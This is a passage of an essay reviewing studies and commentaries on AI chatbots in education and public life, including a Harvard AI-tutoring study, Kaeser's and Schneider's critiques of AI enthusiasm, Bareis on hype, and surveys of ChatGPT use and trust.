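In an encouraging physics study, *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues (2025) compared a carefully built AI tutor with well-taught classes for 194 Harvard students. Tests taken right after the lesson showed that students learned about twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. These were motivated adults using a tool designed by their own lecturers, so the result is little evidence of how less motivated teenagers would learn when using a free chatbot for homework.

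Schools have had to react before such questions are settled. bildung-wissen.eu's *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Bildungsauftrag von Schulen* (2026) describes how AI has cast doubt on the usual ways of testing pupils, and reports growing calls for entirely new kinds of tasks and exams. Schools can move writing back into the classroom under supervision, or let pupils use chatbots and assess something else.

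Two Bern academics in the Forum für Universität und Gesellschaft series favour the second course for universities. Fritz Sager, the vice-rector for teaching, recalls that the first reaction to ChatGPT was often panic. He wants exams to test what students can do with knowledge. He thinks it matters less whether a person or a program wrote a text than whether students can use the program critically. Tobias Hodel, who works in digital humanities, wants students to show that they can argue and reflect, and warns that chatbots invent references.

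Kaeser would probably agree about the arguing, but he is more suspicious of the programme as a whole. He notes that people now demand "algorithmic" literacy alongside language and mathematics, and he sees this as another way people adapt to their devices. He has a point if such courses only teach pupils to write better prompts. But Sager's and Hodel's students couldn't criticise a generated essay without knowing what a good one looks like, and people usually learn that by writing essays themselves. The new curriculum therefore depends on the skills Kaeser wants to protect, although schools with few hours to spare may still drop them.

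### Enthusiasm

Kaeser explains the appeal of AI with a pun on the German verb *bestechen*, which means both to captivate and to bribe. The new devices captivate people with abilities that seem partly superhuman and bribe them with the promise of efficient solutions to nearly every social and political problem. Freeing oneself from this spell would be the first step of a technological enlightenment.

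He objects to blaming "technology" for all this, because there is no such single thing. Engineers, entrepreneurs, investors and "AI evangelists" use technology for particular purposes and sometimes misuse it. Many of them, he says, have an interest in keeping their customers in the "herd warmth" of a docile faith in technology. He is harshest on Elon Musk, whom he calls the patron god of anti-democratic movements. But he also criticises well-meaning computer scientists who try to repair unfair algorithms with better algorithms. He argues that justice and responsibility are political concepts, which nobody can optimise like a machine's performance.

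Kaeser thinks users share the blame. They changed their habits to suit the smartphone without a vote, and he remarks that people are already playing the game by the time a referendum is due on whether to play it. The comparison is pointed for Swiss readers, who vote several times a year.

Some of the essay's details are questionable. Kaeser writes that the GPT models run on people's own computers but need a connection to OpenAI, whereas ChatGPT runs on the company's servers. He is right that OpenAI could withdraw it at any time, but other developers publish models that anyone can download and keep, so the monopoly he fears is less complete than he suggests. He also claims that the most technically advanced societies are the most precarious democracies, but Denmark, Finland and Switzerland seem to be counterexamples.

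Manfred Schneider, a literary scholar from Bochum, had been angrier in a commentary for the NZZ (2023), published on 1 April, four months after ChatGPT's release. With heavy irony, he called the companies that had brought this technology into the world, Facebook, Google, Amazon and others, unsurpassed lovers of humanity. In his view, their algorithms are bringing about the end of journalism, with help from media managers who no longer want to be called publishers. These managers, he writes, have little interest in a critical press and hope to use chatbots to make money from a quite different kind of publication.

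The attack on managers is the more original part, since it is aimed at people who could decide otherwise. The rest is careless. OpenAI released ChatGPT with Microsoft as its main backer, although Google's researchers had invented the underlying design. Schneider also dates the image generator DALL-E to 2018 and says it was trained on several hundred billion pairs of images and texts, whereas OpenAI presented it in 2021 and gave the number as about 250 million. Kaeser's account is broader and calmer, and it leaves users more room to act differently. The publisher describes the essays in Kaeser's 2025 collection as free of both faith in technology and cultural pessimism, and the Bern essay mostly avoids the pessimism.

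Neither of them pays much attention to fear as a part of the excitement, but Bareis (2026) does in *Ask Me Anything*. He examined how the companies presented their chatbots, what prominent people in Silicon Valley wrote and said about them, and how the New York Times reported on them up to August 2024. Bareis finds that the hype drew on alarm as well as praise. Companies presented programs that model language as if they were models of knowledge. Reports of uncanny chatbots and of a battle between technology giants held the public's attention, and talk of an apocalypse alternated with talk of an almost religious calling. On this account, warnings of doom can advertise a product as effectively as praise, though a particular warning may still be true.

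Figures on use only partly fit the picture of a docile herd, since they suggest enthusiasm in private but caution at work. Marcus Moser notes in the Forum für Universität und Gesellschaft booklet that ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months. According to *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a review by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Germany has more paying subscribers than any other country in Europe. Users there are younger, rather better educated and more often male than the population as a whole. German firms have been much slower to adopt the program, and mostly still experiment with it instead of building a strategy on it.

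In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025), a group that included OpenAI economists, sorted a large sample of messages from ordinary accounts. By July 2025 the service had about 700 million weekly users. In about a tenth of the messages, users asked for tutoring or teaching. In roughly two thirds of the messages about writing, they asked the program to edit, criticise or translate a text they had supplied, and in the rest they asked for something new. Most of this writing is therefore some form of revision, which the question "why still learn to write?" leaves out. The categories don't show whether the supplied text was the user's own work, or whether people read the result before they sent it on.

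*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey, Ward and colleagues, 2025), a survey in 47 countries, comes closer to Kaeser's concern. It found that 66 per cent of about 48,000 respondents used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. About two thirds of the employees who used it at work admitted relying on its output without checking it. The "faith in technology" that Kaeser attributes to users is less common than he assumes. These employees better fit his older point about habit, that people can organise their work around a device without believing in it.
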